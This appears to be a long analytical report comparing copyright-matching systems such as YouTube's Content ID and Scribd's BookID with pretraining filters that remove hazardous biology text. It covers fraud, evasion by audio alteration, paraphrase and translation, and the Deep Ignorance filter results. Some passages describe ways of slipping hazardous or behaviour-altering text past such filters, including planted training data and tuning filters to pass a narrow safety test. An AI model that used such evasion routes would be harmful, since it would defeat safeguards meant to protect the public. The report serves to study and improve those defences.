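- Platforms must not block lawful uploads. A filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material would be incompatible with freedom of expression.
- Users can rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche, and platforms must tell them so.
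- Platforms have no general duty to monitor. They act on relevant and necessary information from rights holders, and nobody can require them to block material if they would have to assess its legality independently.
- Platforms must provide a fast and effective complaint procedure. Rights holders have to justify their requests, a human has to review the decision, and users can still go to an out-of-court body or a judge.

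The complaint procedure applies in addition to the ban on blocking lawful uploads, so a platform can't defend an indiscriminate filter by saying that users are free to appeal. The requirement for human review addresses a suspicion, expressed in 16 of the videos Kaye and Gray studied, that large companies answer disputes automatically.

The court left open how software should recognise a parody. Germany's implementing law relies on quantity instead. It presumes that certain small excerpts are lawful, such as up to 15 seconds of a song, if the uploader has used less than half of the work and combined the excerpt with other material. A computer can apply this test, but it is crude, since a parody may need 40 seconds and some 15-second clips are plain copying. Platforms must generally keep videos that pass the test online while they deal with a complaint.

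It isn't clear how well the safeguards work in practice. Hallinan and colleagues cite research suggesting that copyright takedowns on YouTube increased after the directive came into effect, but many of the additional takedowns could have been justified.

### Hazard filters have no natural complainant

All these procedures depend on someone who notices the error and wants it fixed. When YouTube blocks a video, it tells the uploader, who knows what is in the video and has a reason to want it restored. If a hazard filter drops a virologist's paper from a training set, the developer doesn't tell her. Her colleagues can still read the paper in the journal, so she has lost very little, and she might prefer the exclusion if she dislikes AI companies using her work.

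Removing harmless documents can hurt people who use the model later. A vaccine researcher might get a vague answer about how a virus enters cells because the filter removed several thousand such papers on the subject. But the answer could also be vague because the model is small, or because later training taught it to be cautious. The researcher can't tell which, and will probably use another model. If the researcher did complain to the developer, they could only report a weak answer, and someone would still have to trace it back to the missing documents.

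Platforms also learn when their copyright filters miss something, because a record label that finds an unlicensed copy of its song can report it. Hazardous knowledge has no equivalent owner to report these misses. A biosecurity expert may happen to find that a model can provide hazardous information, but this would be after training, and it wouldn't show which documents the filter had missed.

European law is of limited help here because removing a paper from a training set doesn't prevent anyone from publishing or reading it. Its approach to doubtful cases may not suit hazard filters either. Under Article 17, a platform can leave a borderline upload online and wait for the rights holder to send a notice. A developer can't correct a mistake in a similar way once the model has learned from a document, so it may reasonably prefer to remove borderline material. That makes false positives more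 likely, and nobody complains about them in this setting.

A developer that removes too much ordinary biology ends up with a worse product, whereas a copyright claimant can profit from a wrong claim. This should discourage the developer from making very large errors that show up in standard tests, but it probably won't do much to protect a narrow subject with few paying customers.

### What could replace appeals

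The most direct substitute is for experts to review a random sample of what the filter removed, much as Urban and her colleagues did with takedown notices. In the billion-document example, where only 0.9% of removed documents were hazardous, experts who read 1,000 removed documents would find about nine hazardous ones. At ten minutes per document, this would take around 170 hours, which would cost little compared with months of pretraining. The developer could do it before training, while it can still adjust the threshold. At least two people should judge each document, preferably not the people who wrote the labelling instructions, since they may repeat the filter's mistakes.

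Sampling is much worse at finding hazardous documents that the filter kept. In the same example, these make up about one in 198,000 of the kept documents, so a random sample of 10,000 would have a 5% chance of containing one. Reviewers could concentrate on documents that scored just below the threshold, but they would miss hazardous documents that the classifier confidently scored as harmless.

Developers could also publish removal statistics, as YouTube does. The share of documents removed in each field, language and type of source would be more informative than a total. Microbiologists could see, for example, that the filter had removed 40% of their textbooks. Such figures can't show whether the removals were justified, but reviewers could use them to decide where to look. Developers could go further and let authors check whether the filter had removed their own papers. Authors could then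 dispute removals they would otherwise not know about. But if the lookup service were open to everyone, people could also test documents one by one and assemble a list of those the developer considers dangerous. The service would have to verify authorship or limit the number of searches.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also suggests giving vetted researchers a fuller model. This restores some of what they lost and could also reveal filtering errors. If two models differ only in whether the developer filtered their training data, a virologist can ask both the same routine questions, and any consistent gap on harmless material points to something the filter shouldn't have removed. Training and securing a second model is expensive, though. Vetting would also tend to favour established laboratories, just as access to Content ID favours large rights holders, so a student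 or a clinic in a poor country might have only the filtered model and no way of knowing what it lacks.

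## False claims and disguised uploads

Many of Content ID's mistakes are accidental, but people also game the system. Some claim music they don't own so that the system pays them for it, which adds to the false positives. Others alter a work they have copied so that the system won't recognise it, which adds to the false negatives. Better matching helps only against these disguised uploads, because in a false claim the match is correct but the claimed owner is wrong.

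### The MediaMuv fraud

In 2016, Webster Batista Fernandez found that many songs on the internet weren't earning royalties for anyone. He began uploading them to YouTube and claiming to own them, as he admitted in his *Plea Agreement* (2022) with the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona. In early 2017, he and a partner, Jose Teran, set up a company called MediaMuv to do this on a larger scale.

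They gained access by claiming to own other people's music. On 13 February 2017, Batista emailed YouTube under another person's name, said that MediaMuv owned more than 50,000 songs, and asked to use the content management system, the software through which rights holders manage their claims. MediaMuv signed a contract with YouTube and another with an outside company that helped administer its music. TorrentFreak's *'Lead' YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* reports that MediaMuv was never a direct member of Content ID and relied on the outside company's access, which is hard to reconcile with the YouTube contract Batista described.

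The two men still had to find most of the songs. They hired between five and eight people to search YouTube for Latin music that nobody was monetising, and had them make up record labels for it. In July 2017 they forged three contracts with companies that supposedly managed some of the artists. They also sent emails in the names of MediaMuv employees who didn't exist.

The scheme brought in about $23.5 million over nearly five years, an average of around $470 per song, or roughly $100 per song each year, although the popular songs must have earned far more. Musicians who had never collected this money could easily miss that someone else was collecting it. And if nobody else had registered a song, YouTube had no competing reference file to alert it to the false claim.

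Some people did notice and complain. In the *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2023), the U.S. Attorney's Office quotes Teran's answer to one complaint, in which he refused to share any revenue, said that MediaMuv had contracts, and offered to "keep discussing this in front of a federal judge". YouTube lets the claimant decide the first rounds of a dispute, so a fraudulent claimant can reject complaints and hope that the real owner gives up.

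Criminal investigators from the US Internal Revenue Service eventually stopped the scheme. They had interviewed Teran by October 2019, but a grand jury didn't indict the two men until November 2021, and YouTube kept paying briefly after that. On 30 November, $285,344 in royalties reached an account that Teran controlled, and he moved about $191,000 of it to a bank account he had opened that day. YouTube withheld further payments after his first court appearance.

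Both men pleaded guilty. A judge sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison in June 2023, according to the prosecutors' announcement, *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023). Batista later received 46 months. Hundreds of artists came forward, and the court ordered the men to pay $3.3 million in restitution, as TorrentFreak reported in *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. That is about 14% of what they took. Prosecutors had struggled to reach the victims, most of whom lived outside the United States.

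It is hard to know how common such frauds are. Prosecutors found this one partly because it was so large, and someone who claimed 50 songs instead of 50,000 would probably attract much less attention.

### Open and restricted tools

YouTube tries to prevent fraud by limiting who can use its most powerful tools, and its figures on attempted abuse suggest that this helps. The table shows how YouTube classified the videos named in removal requests in the second half of 2023.

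| Tool | Who can use it | Abusive | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone | 6.17% | 6.48% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Channels in YouTube's Partner Program and anyone who has filed a valid removal request | 0.96% | 4.04% |
| Enterprise Webform | Content ID partners and a few others | 0.00% | 1.34% |

YouTube's reviewers class a request as abusive if they think someone deliberately made a false claim of ownership. Typical offenders pretend to be a celebrity or a large company, or try to remove a competitor's video. Some backdate their own work so they appear to have made it first. Invalid requests are more often misunderstandings, such as a trademark complaint on a copyright form.

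The web form's abuse rate was 8.6% in the first half of 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. TorrentFreak later reported that the rate was still above 6% in 2025, more than ten times the rate for all the other removal tools combined.

But these are only the attempts that YouTube caught. A false request that fools the reviewers counts as a valid removal. The table also leaves out Content ID claims, so the MediaMuv fraud would not have appeared in it, even though the two men had talked their way into the most restricted system.

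In October 2026, a company called Media Nov Records made a false copyright claim against musician Samantha Shokin's 50-second version of a public-domain Bulgarian folk song, and YouTube removed it, according to Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*. Shokin had the original recordings, but YouTube rejected both of her counter-notices because it was "unclear" whether she had a valid reason for filing them. The company later withdrew its claim, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026).

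Restricting access also leaves small rights holders' work unprotected. Content ID doesn't detect copies of unregistered songs, and a stranger may register a song before its owner does, as MediaMuv did with thousands of songs. YouTube suggests that small rights holders go through a service provider that has access, but the provider then has to check who owns each work, which MediaMuv's provider failed to do.

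YouTube's partial remedy is to check the reference files. Staff use software and manual review to find suspicious files, then ask the partner about them. If the partner doesn't answer, YouTube deletes the file and releases every claim that came from it, so one correction can undo thousands of errors. This probably works better for birdsong or NASA footage than for a stolen song by a little-known singer, because the stolen song looks like any other.

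### Altering a recording

People who want to post music they don't own often alter the audio to get past fingerprint systems on social networks, according to *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025). For example, they slightly change the recording's speed or pitch, or cover it with other sounds.

Fingerprints cope with some of these changes much better than others. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) compared several published systems, though not Content ID. One relies on the loudest points, or peaks, in a recording, like the Shazam design described earlier. It still recognised 88% of clips when loud music from other songs was playing over them. But small changes in pitch or speed defeated every fingerprint designed to identify a particular recording. A change in pitch, unlike added noise, moves every peak. Even the best system overall,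 which found 86% of all altered clips, found only 6% after one such change.

A system that described the general content of the music found 91% of the clips after the pitch change, but only 17% after the researchers added noise. An operator could combine several methods, as Content ID does when it looks for melodies as well as recordings, but each added method can produce its own false matches.

Changes designed to defeat a detector can be smaller than ordinary damage. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) altered 30-second excerpts from two hit songs and tested them on Content ID and AudioTag, a free song-recognition service. They didn't know how either system worked internally. Both systems recognised the original excerpts but missed the altered ones.

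Content ID was harder to evade than AudioTag. The largest change to the signal had to be about three times as big, and listeners could plainly hear it, though they would still have recognised the song immediately. Random noise had to be about three times stronger still before Content ID missed the songs. Two songs are enough to prove that evasion was possible in 2019, but not to show how often it would have worked, and YouTube has had seven years since then to improve the system.

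Saadatpanah and colleagues also give a reason to expect this weakness in any copyright filter. An app that identifies songs can offer its best guess when it is unsure, because a wrong guess does little harm. But most uploads checked by a copyright filter contain nothing protected, so even a low error rate would produce many false claims. The operator therefore has to set a strict threshold for a match, which can let altered copies through. A hazard filter with a threshold strict enough to spare ordinary biology could miss altered hazardous text in the same way.

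Newer fingerprinting systems narrow the gap by training on altered audio. In *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) took models pretrained on large amounts of music and trained them further on stretched, compressed and pitch-shifted recordings. The resulting fingerprints consistently beat those from models without this pretraining. Several of the researchers work for SoundPatrol, which sells music detection, so an outside test would be useful. Saadatpanah and colleagues had also warned that training on common distortions doesn't protect a system against changes designed to defeat it.

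### AI covers and imitated voices

AI music generators now make it easy to produce a new recording that keeps much of an old song. The new audio need not contain any of the original recording, so a fingerprint of that recording may be of little use in detecting the copy.

Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem*, tested a different kind of matching, designed to recognise the same song in different performances. They took 20-second excerpts from the disputed passages in 70 real plagiarism allegations. They used three AI generators to re-create those excerpts and altered the pitch and speed of many of the results.

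Their simplest detector measured one overall distance between two excerpts and reported a match if that distance was below a fixed threshold. They also trained a classifier that used hundreds of separate differences between the excerpts. The table shows the recall of each.

| Material compared with the original | Fixed threshold | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The original at a different pitch or speed | 95.2% | 99.3% |
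| Alleged plagiarism by a human | 30.6% | 86.5% |
| AI re-creation | 15.0% | 56.5% |
| AI re-creation at a different pitch or speed | 10.3% | 50.0% |

The classifier found several times as many AI re-creations as the fixed threshold did, so the resemblance was still detectable. But its overall precision was 84.2%, compared with 92.8% for the threshold. Given the number of pairs in the test, this implies it wrongly matched about 6% of unrelated excerpts, up from about 1%. Many of the unrelated pairs were deliberately confusing, but about a third of all the pairs were true matches, a far higher share than a platform would find by comparing uploads with millions of songs. Koutsikos and colleagues recommend using the classifier to pick out cases for experts to review.

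A soundalike, a new song that imitates a famous singer's voice, is harder still because it may copy neither a recording nor a melody. YouTube has begun to treat this as a separate problem. By August 2026, it listed claims over AI likenesses next to Content ID matches and gave them their own four dispute categories, according to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*.

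In December YouTube started rolling out a tool that scans for AI imitations of an artist's singing voice (Diab 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). The artist can ask for the video's removal or leave it up. The tool covers only artists who take part, just as a reference database covers only the files in it. YouTube is also excluding fully AI-generated tracks from its subscription payouts, which makes soundalikes less profitable even when nobody detects the imitation.

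### Who would game a hazard filter

Deliberate disguise should be much rarer in ordinary web pages than in YouTube uploads. Someone who uploads a film to YouTube wants it to stay there, so they may have a reason to disguise it. Most people whose writing ends up in a training set don't care whether it passes a filter. For example, a microbiologist who posted her lecture notes in 2014 wasn't thinking about AI and would gain nothing by getting them past a classifier. Hazardous material will still turn up in unfamiliar wording because people translate and summarise things, usually without meaning to evade a filter.

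False claims should be rare too, because nobody earns royalties when a hazard filter removes a document, and outsiders can't normally add examples to the developer's list of hazardous material. Authors who object to AI training might try to make their own pages look hazardous, but the developer would usually lose only a few pages from each author.

People who plant data are an exception. They publish text hoping that a developer will train on it. If they already have dangerous information, they don't need a model that knows it for their own use, so they may want to spread it to others or make the model misbehave. A filter that looks for dangerous knowledge could easily miss text meant to change a model's behaviour.

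But they would have trouble finding out whether a disguise had worked. YouTube checks a video during the upload and warns the uploader about likely claims before publication, so the uploader can keep adjusting the video. Even Saadatpanah and colleagues had to make larger changes to get past Content ID. Someone who plants a web page might wait a year for the finished model and still not know whether the page was in the training data. If a developer published its classifier for outside audits, anyone could test a page in advance.

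Suppliers of synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training, have a more ordinary motive, which is to get the customer to accept their product. A supplier that keeps revising whatever the customer's filter rejects may unintentionally produce documents that pass the filter but are still hazardous. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) found that harmful training data can pass safety screening, though it studied misaligned behaviour and not dangerous knowledge. A developer could reduce the risk by checking purchases with a second filter whose results the supplier never sees.

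Developers may have the strongest motive, because a low score on a test of hazardous knowledge supports their case for releasing a model. Suppose a dangerous subject has 1,000 topics and the test covers 100 of them. A filter that removed only documents on those 100 topics might reduce the model's score to the level of guessing while leaving the other 900 topics in the training data. This could happen without bad faith, since a team with few labelled examples might use the test questions to train its classifier, or keep adjusting the threshold until the score looked good.

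Outside experts could check for this by writing new questions after the developer finishes the filter. The questions would need to cover the other 900 topics, because new questions about the original 100 would probably produce the same low score.

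## Text matching and paraphrase

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea. Someone who learns a method of making bread from a cookery book and explains it in their own words has usually infringed nothing, so a copyright filter can correctly let the explanation through. A hazard filter would have to catch paraphrases, because instructions for doing something dangerous are just as dangerous in completely different words.

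Copyright covers translations and very close paraphrases as well as exact copies, so a text-matching filter can miss some copies that a court would count as infringing. But a thorough enough rewording may get past the filter without infringing, and copyright systems have little reason to look for such rewordings.

### How text matching works

To compare two documents, a program usually strips out punctuation and capital letters, then cuts each text into overlapping sequences of, say, three words. "The baker mixes flour" gives "the baker mixes" and "baker mixes flour". If A is the set of sequences in one text and B is the set in the other, their Jaccard overlap is:

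J = |A∩B| / |A∪B|

This is the number of distinct sequences that occur in both texts, divided by the number that occur in either. It is 1 if the texts contain exactly the same sequences and 0 if they share none.

Consider three sentences about bread:

- Original: "The baker mixes flour and water and leaves the dough to rise overnight."
- Light edit: "The baker mixes flour and water and allows the dough to rise overnight."
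- Full paraphrase: "Dough made from flour and water in the evening has puffed up by morning."

The original has 13 words and therefore 11 three-word sequences. The light edit replaces one word, which changes three of these sequences and leaves eight unchanged. The two sentences together contain 14 distinct sequences, so the overlap is 8/14. The paraphrase shares only one sequence with the original, "flour and water".

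| Compared with the original | Three-word sequences | Five-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 8/14 = 0.57 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| Full paraphrase | 1/22 = 0.05 | 0/19 = 0 |

Longer sequences produce fewer coincidental matches, but each changed word alters more of the sequences. With 13-word sequences, a length that AI developers use, the original sentence contains only one sequence, and the lightly edited version doesn't share it. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either. At 0.05, the paraphrase would nearly count as a match, but so would many unrelated recipes that mention flour and water.

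Comparing every pair in a collection of a billion documents this way would take far too long, so large systems often estimate the overlap with a method called MinHash. A hash function turns each sequence into an effectively random number. The program applies the same function to every sequence in a document and keeps the smallest result. Each distinct sequence across two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the documents' minimums match exactly when the sequence that produced it occurs in both. The probability of a match is therefore |A∩B| / |A∪B|, the Jaccard overlap.

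One comparison provides very little information, so the program repeats this with, for example, 128 hash functions and stores 128 numbers per document, however long the document is. On average, the light edit would match the original on about 73 of the 128 numbers and the paraphrase on about 6. The standard error of the estimate is √(J(1−J)/128), or about 0.04 for the light edit. This is accurate enough for most purposes, but the method still measures only shared wording.

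Copyright fingerprints for text can work in much the same way. The patent *Copy detection for digitally-formatted works* describes one as a list of hash values, each calculated from a sequence of words at least 100 characters long.

### Scribd's BookID

The document-sharing website Scribd checks uploads with a system called BookID. According to Scribd's *Frequently Asked Questions about Copyrights and the DMCA* (2020), BookID analyses a text for "semantic data" and encodes it as a fingerprint. Smashwords (2014), a distributor that supplied ebooks to Scribd, described the data as word count, letter frequency, phrases and other elements. Most of these would change in a thorough paraphrase, although the word "semantic" suggests meaning.

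Like YouTube's Content ID, BookID can only find copies of works in its database. Scribd told publishers that it needed an unencrypted copy of each book, according to Publishers Weekly's *Scribd responds to Writer Beware on pirated content*. SFWA's *Scribd's New Ebook Subscription Service* (2014) reports that the writers' organisation found an unauthorised copy of a well-known science fiction anthology on the site in January 2014. It isn't clear whether the matching failed or Scribd had no reference file for the book. Scribd released a major update a few months later.

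Scribd also rescans its library periodically to remove copies that people uploaded before it had the fingerprint. Scribd (2026) said in April that it blocks or removes "high-confidence" matches, that no automated system can catch everything, and that it was testing new ways to find similar documents. It doesn't seem to have published error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much rewording would make BookID miss a copy.

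### Filters on what a model writes

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. GitHub's code-suggestion tool, Copilot, therefore let users block suggestions that matched roughly 150 characters of public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested whether this kind of filter was enough to stop models from reproducing their training data.

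They built a stricter filter for models whose training data was public. Each time a model chose its next token (a word or part of a word), the filter checked whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the model had to choose a different token. To save memory, they limited the main experiments to sequences that occurred at least ten times in the data.

The filter blocked every exact copy of those sequences, but the models still produced near copies, with a changed spelling, different punctuation or a synonym, even when nobody was trying to get around the filter. In a separate measurement without the filter, Ippolito and colleagues counted up to twice as much text as memorised when they included near copies.

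They defined a near copy as an output that scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of text similarity based on shared word sequences, and warned that this definition could count too many or too few. A complete paraphrase would have scored low, so the doubling is weak evidence of how often models restate their training data in new words.

### Reworded test questions

Developers also use text matching to keep test questions out of the training data, a process called decontamination. A model trained on the questions can get a misleadingly high score. OpenAI treated a shared sequence of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared string of 50 characters for GPT-4.

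Decontamination, the removal of test questions from training data, is a useful comparison for hazard filtering because researchers can measure what a model learns from the text that a filter misses. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a language model to reword the questions in three tests. A check for shared ten-word sequences found none of the reworded questions. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its score on that test rose from 54.8 to 85.9. The same procedure raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 28.7 to 95.3.

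The model trained on the reworded MMLU questions 16 times, which is an extreme amount of exposure. The experiment showed that a word-overlap check can miss text that teaches a model the answers, but it did not show that the amount of such text in ordinary training data would matter.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the ordinary training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates" of test problems, meaning texts that pose the same problem in other words or a more general version of it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming competition problems. They then ran published decontamination methods on these duplicates.

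| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-word overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| MinHash with 13-word overlap | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Many of these duplicates were probably written independently, so they aren't paraphrases in the usual sense. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and thousands of programmers must have written one without seeing the test. A hazard filter faces the same difficulty, because two people can describe the same dangerous procedure without either copying the other.

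Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They added synthetic duplicates at that rate for half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained on clean data. A small amount of missed text can therefore have a large effect. But MuSR questions resemble one another, so practice on some plausibly helps with the rest. Learning one fact about a virus may help much less with another.

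Developers still use word-overlap checks. One check flagged only 243 of about 62 million documents in the training data for *FLUX* (2026). That figure covers exact and nearly exact copies, so the data may still have contained reworded test questions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a similar check with sequences of 8 to 13 words, and notes that simple text matching can miss translated test questions, which can still inflate scores.

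### Judging meaning instead of wording

A model can turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Classifiers generally work from representations like this, so they can learn that "puffed up by morning" and "rise overnight" describe much the same thing.

Yang and colleagues compared several methods on pairs of questions from three MMLU subjects. In half the pairs, one question was a reworded version of the other. They also tested a two-step method that uses embeddings to find the most similar texts and then asks a language model to judge each pair. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores across the three subjects. Random guessing would score 0.5.

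| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-word overlap | 0 | 0 |
| English embedding | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Multilingual embedding | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embedding and language-model judge | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

Embeddings were far better than word overlap, but still unreliable. The 0.11 score for American history implies that the multilingual embedding missed about nine in ten of the reworded questions. This is partly because no single threshold suits every subject. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 might work for algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would wrongly match many algebra questions. A hazard filter that covers several sciences could have the same problem.

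The language-model judge did best, although real training data contains far fewer true matches than this test did. Spiesberger and colleagues checked a similar judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the equivalent or identical pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the unrelated ones. When one problem was only part of the other, the judge missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs and 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs. The search was so expensive that they covered only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

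Even the best of these judges had an original question to compare with each text. A hazard classifier would have no original, so these scores probably overstate how well it would handle paraphrase.

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to testing this on a hazard filter. Nearly all of their labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model turn the papers that stood in for hazardous material into lectures, exams and articles. Their first-stage keyword list still flagged 98% of the stand-in documents in a test set where about three quarters of those documents were rewrites. This is encouraging, but a lecture about a virus will usually still name the virus, so the result doesn't show how well the list would work on rewrites that also dropped the technical terms.

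### Translation, jargon and code

O'Brien and colleagues trained on an English-language web corpus, so their experiments don't cover translation. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose toxicity filter covered nine languages, with a separate classifier for each. The filter removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. This keeps one language's scores from dominating the others, but it removes 5% of the documents in each language regardless of how many are toxic. Doing the same for weapons biology would require expert labels in every language.

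There seems to be no published test of how many hazardous documents a pretraining filter misses in other languages. A small privacy experiment suggests that the number could be large. *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026) tested a language model instructed in English to block requests that would leak private information from documents. The model let through at least one leaking request for 3 of 30 documents when the requests were in Arabic, and for 7 of 17 when they were in Swahili. With so few documents, the true Swahili rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 64%. A second model blocked almost everything, but the experiment didn't measure how many harmless requests it blocked.

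It is less clear how much a missed translation would matter. After Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on MMLU questions in Chinese, it scored 80.9 on the English originals, so the answers had transferred between languages. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, found much less transfer under more ordinary conditions. They took a model that had learned facts in English and continued its pretraining on Persian text from which they had removed those facts. Under the strictest removal, a large majority of the facts the model had learned in English were unavailable in Persian. Rarer facts about Persian subjects hardly transferred.

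If this also holds in the other direction, a few hazardous documents in Persian may add little to a model's answers in English. But someone could ask in Persian, so a developer should test the finished model in every language the filter might have handled badly.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a hazard filter on jargon. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it may miss shorthand that those examples don't contain. Bakers, for instance, say "75% hydration" when a dough has three parts water to four parts flour by weight. A classifier trained on ordinary recipes might not recognise this as a reference to water.

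A program can look completely different when translated into another programming language. Yang and colleagues tested embeddings from CodeLlama, a code-writing model, on reworded Python exercises and got an F1 of 0.90. When they translated the exercises into C and JavaScript, the F1 fell to 0.44 and 0.50, no better than guessing. The language-model judge stayed above 0.97. Spiesberger and colleagues also tried two detectors designed for code, and each caught only about 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates. All of these tests used harmless exercises, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable public test of a hazard filter on translated code.

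### Knowledge assembled from harmless documents

A filter might remove every document that states a dangerous fact and still leave enough clues for a model to infer it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this with harmless facts in *Connecting the Dots*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places labelled only with codes, such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no training example gave the place's location. The model still identified City 50337 as Paris, and correctly answered what people ate there, more often than a baseline did.

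Other models estimated the bias of a coin from individual flips or worked out a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. They did this without seeing the examples again when questioned and without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some functions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes related results, including models that learned to choose risky options and then reported that they were risk-takers.

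This result should not be applied directly to hazard filters. The model was trained on about 5,000 examples for each unnamed place, in a dataset that contained nothing else, whereas clues in pretraining data would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. GPT-3.5 also had to connect a new label only to a city it had already learned a great deal about, Paris, which is probably easier than reconstructing a procedure that no document describes. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to combine separate facts without writing out the steps, but only with a lot of training data.

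However, models can learn a surprising amount from fragments. In its 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI reported that GPT-2 could translate some French into English, even though the company had filtered non-English web pages out of the training data and only a little French remained. Current models can also write out long chains of reasoning, so they may be able to combine facts when answering a question even if they never combined them during training.

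A filter that scores documents one at a time can't do much to stop a model from inferring removed knowledge from the documents that remain. Treutlein and colleagues give descriptions of standard laboratory protocols as an example of text that might contain implicit evidence, and removing all of those would also remove a lot of ordinary biology. No published experiment seems to have measured how much removed hazardous knowledge a model can rebuild this way. A developer could study this safely with a harmless subject by removing every document that states certain facts, then testing whether larger models, or models that reason for longer, can still work them out.

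## The Deep Ignorance biology filter

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford carried out one of the most detailed public tests of a hazard filter. They released the results in August 2025 and published them at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They trained several language models from scratch, some without most of the text on dual-use biology. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on a test of that subject and about as well on general tests. They were also slow to learn the missing material later. But the filter removed a lot of harmless text, and the researchers built it from the same papers that experts had used to write the test.

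According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, had long wondered whether developers could stop AI from helping to build a biological weapon by never teaching it how. AI companies have the money and expertise to find out, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that they have little incentive to publish details of their training data, partly because this could expose them to copyright lawsuits.

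### A keyword list and a classifier

Deep Ignorance used WMDP as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge. WMDP is a multiple-choice test that experts wrote about subjects close to weapons work, such as laboratory methods in virology, and its questions are fairly harmless in themselves. The biology part has 1,273 questions and comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects and about 66,000 papers on general biology. The filter had to find text like the 24,453 stand-in papers among 410 million web documents.

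The filter's first stage is a keyword list. A language model read about 15,000 of the stand-in papers, picked out technical terms, and checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. A simple program looked for these terms in every document. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.

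The second stage is a classifier that reviews the rest. The researchers trained it on 198,184 examples, including the labelled papers, rewritten versions of them, and web pages labelled by a language model. It scores long documents in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold this low, a document passes only if the classifier rates every chunk as almost certainly harmless.

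Most of the results come from two versions of the filter, called strong and weak. In pretraining, on 500 billion tokens of web pages, both removed every document with two or more listed terms. This took out 8.42% of the documents, or about 34.5 million. The two filters differed only in a short final stage of training, on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The strong filter applied the same rule there and removed 9.36% of the documents. The weak filter also ran the flagged documents through the classifier, which cleared almost half of them, so only 4.96% were removed.

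Filtering added very little to the compute needed for training. Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 0.83% of the compute for one training run, and the weak filter took 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% went to generating rewritten examples for the classifier. The compute for filtering doesn't grow with the size of the model, so its share should be smaller for a larger model.

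### What the filtered models knew

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens with the same settings. Only the data differed, so the filter probably caused any large difference in scores.

A model can beat chance on WMDP without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version without the list of options, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

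| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
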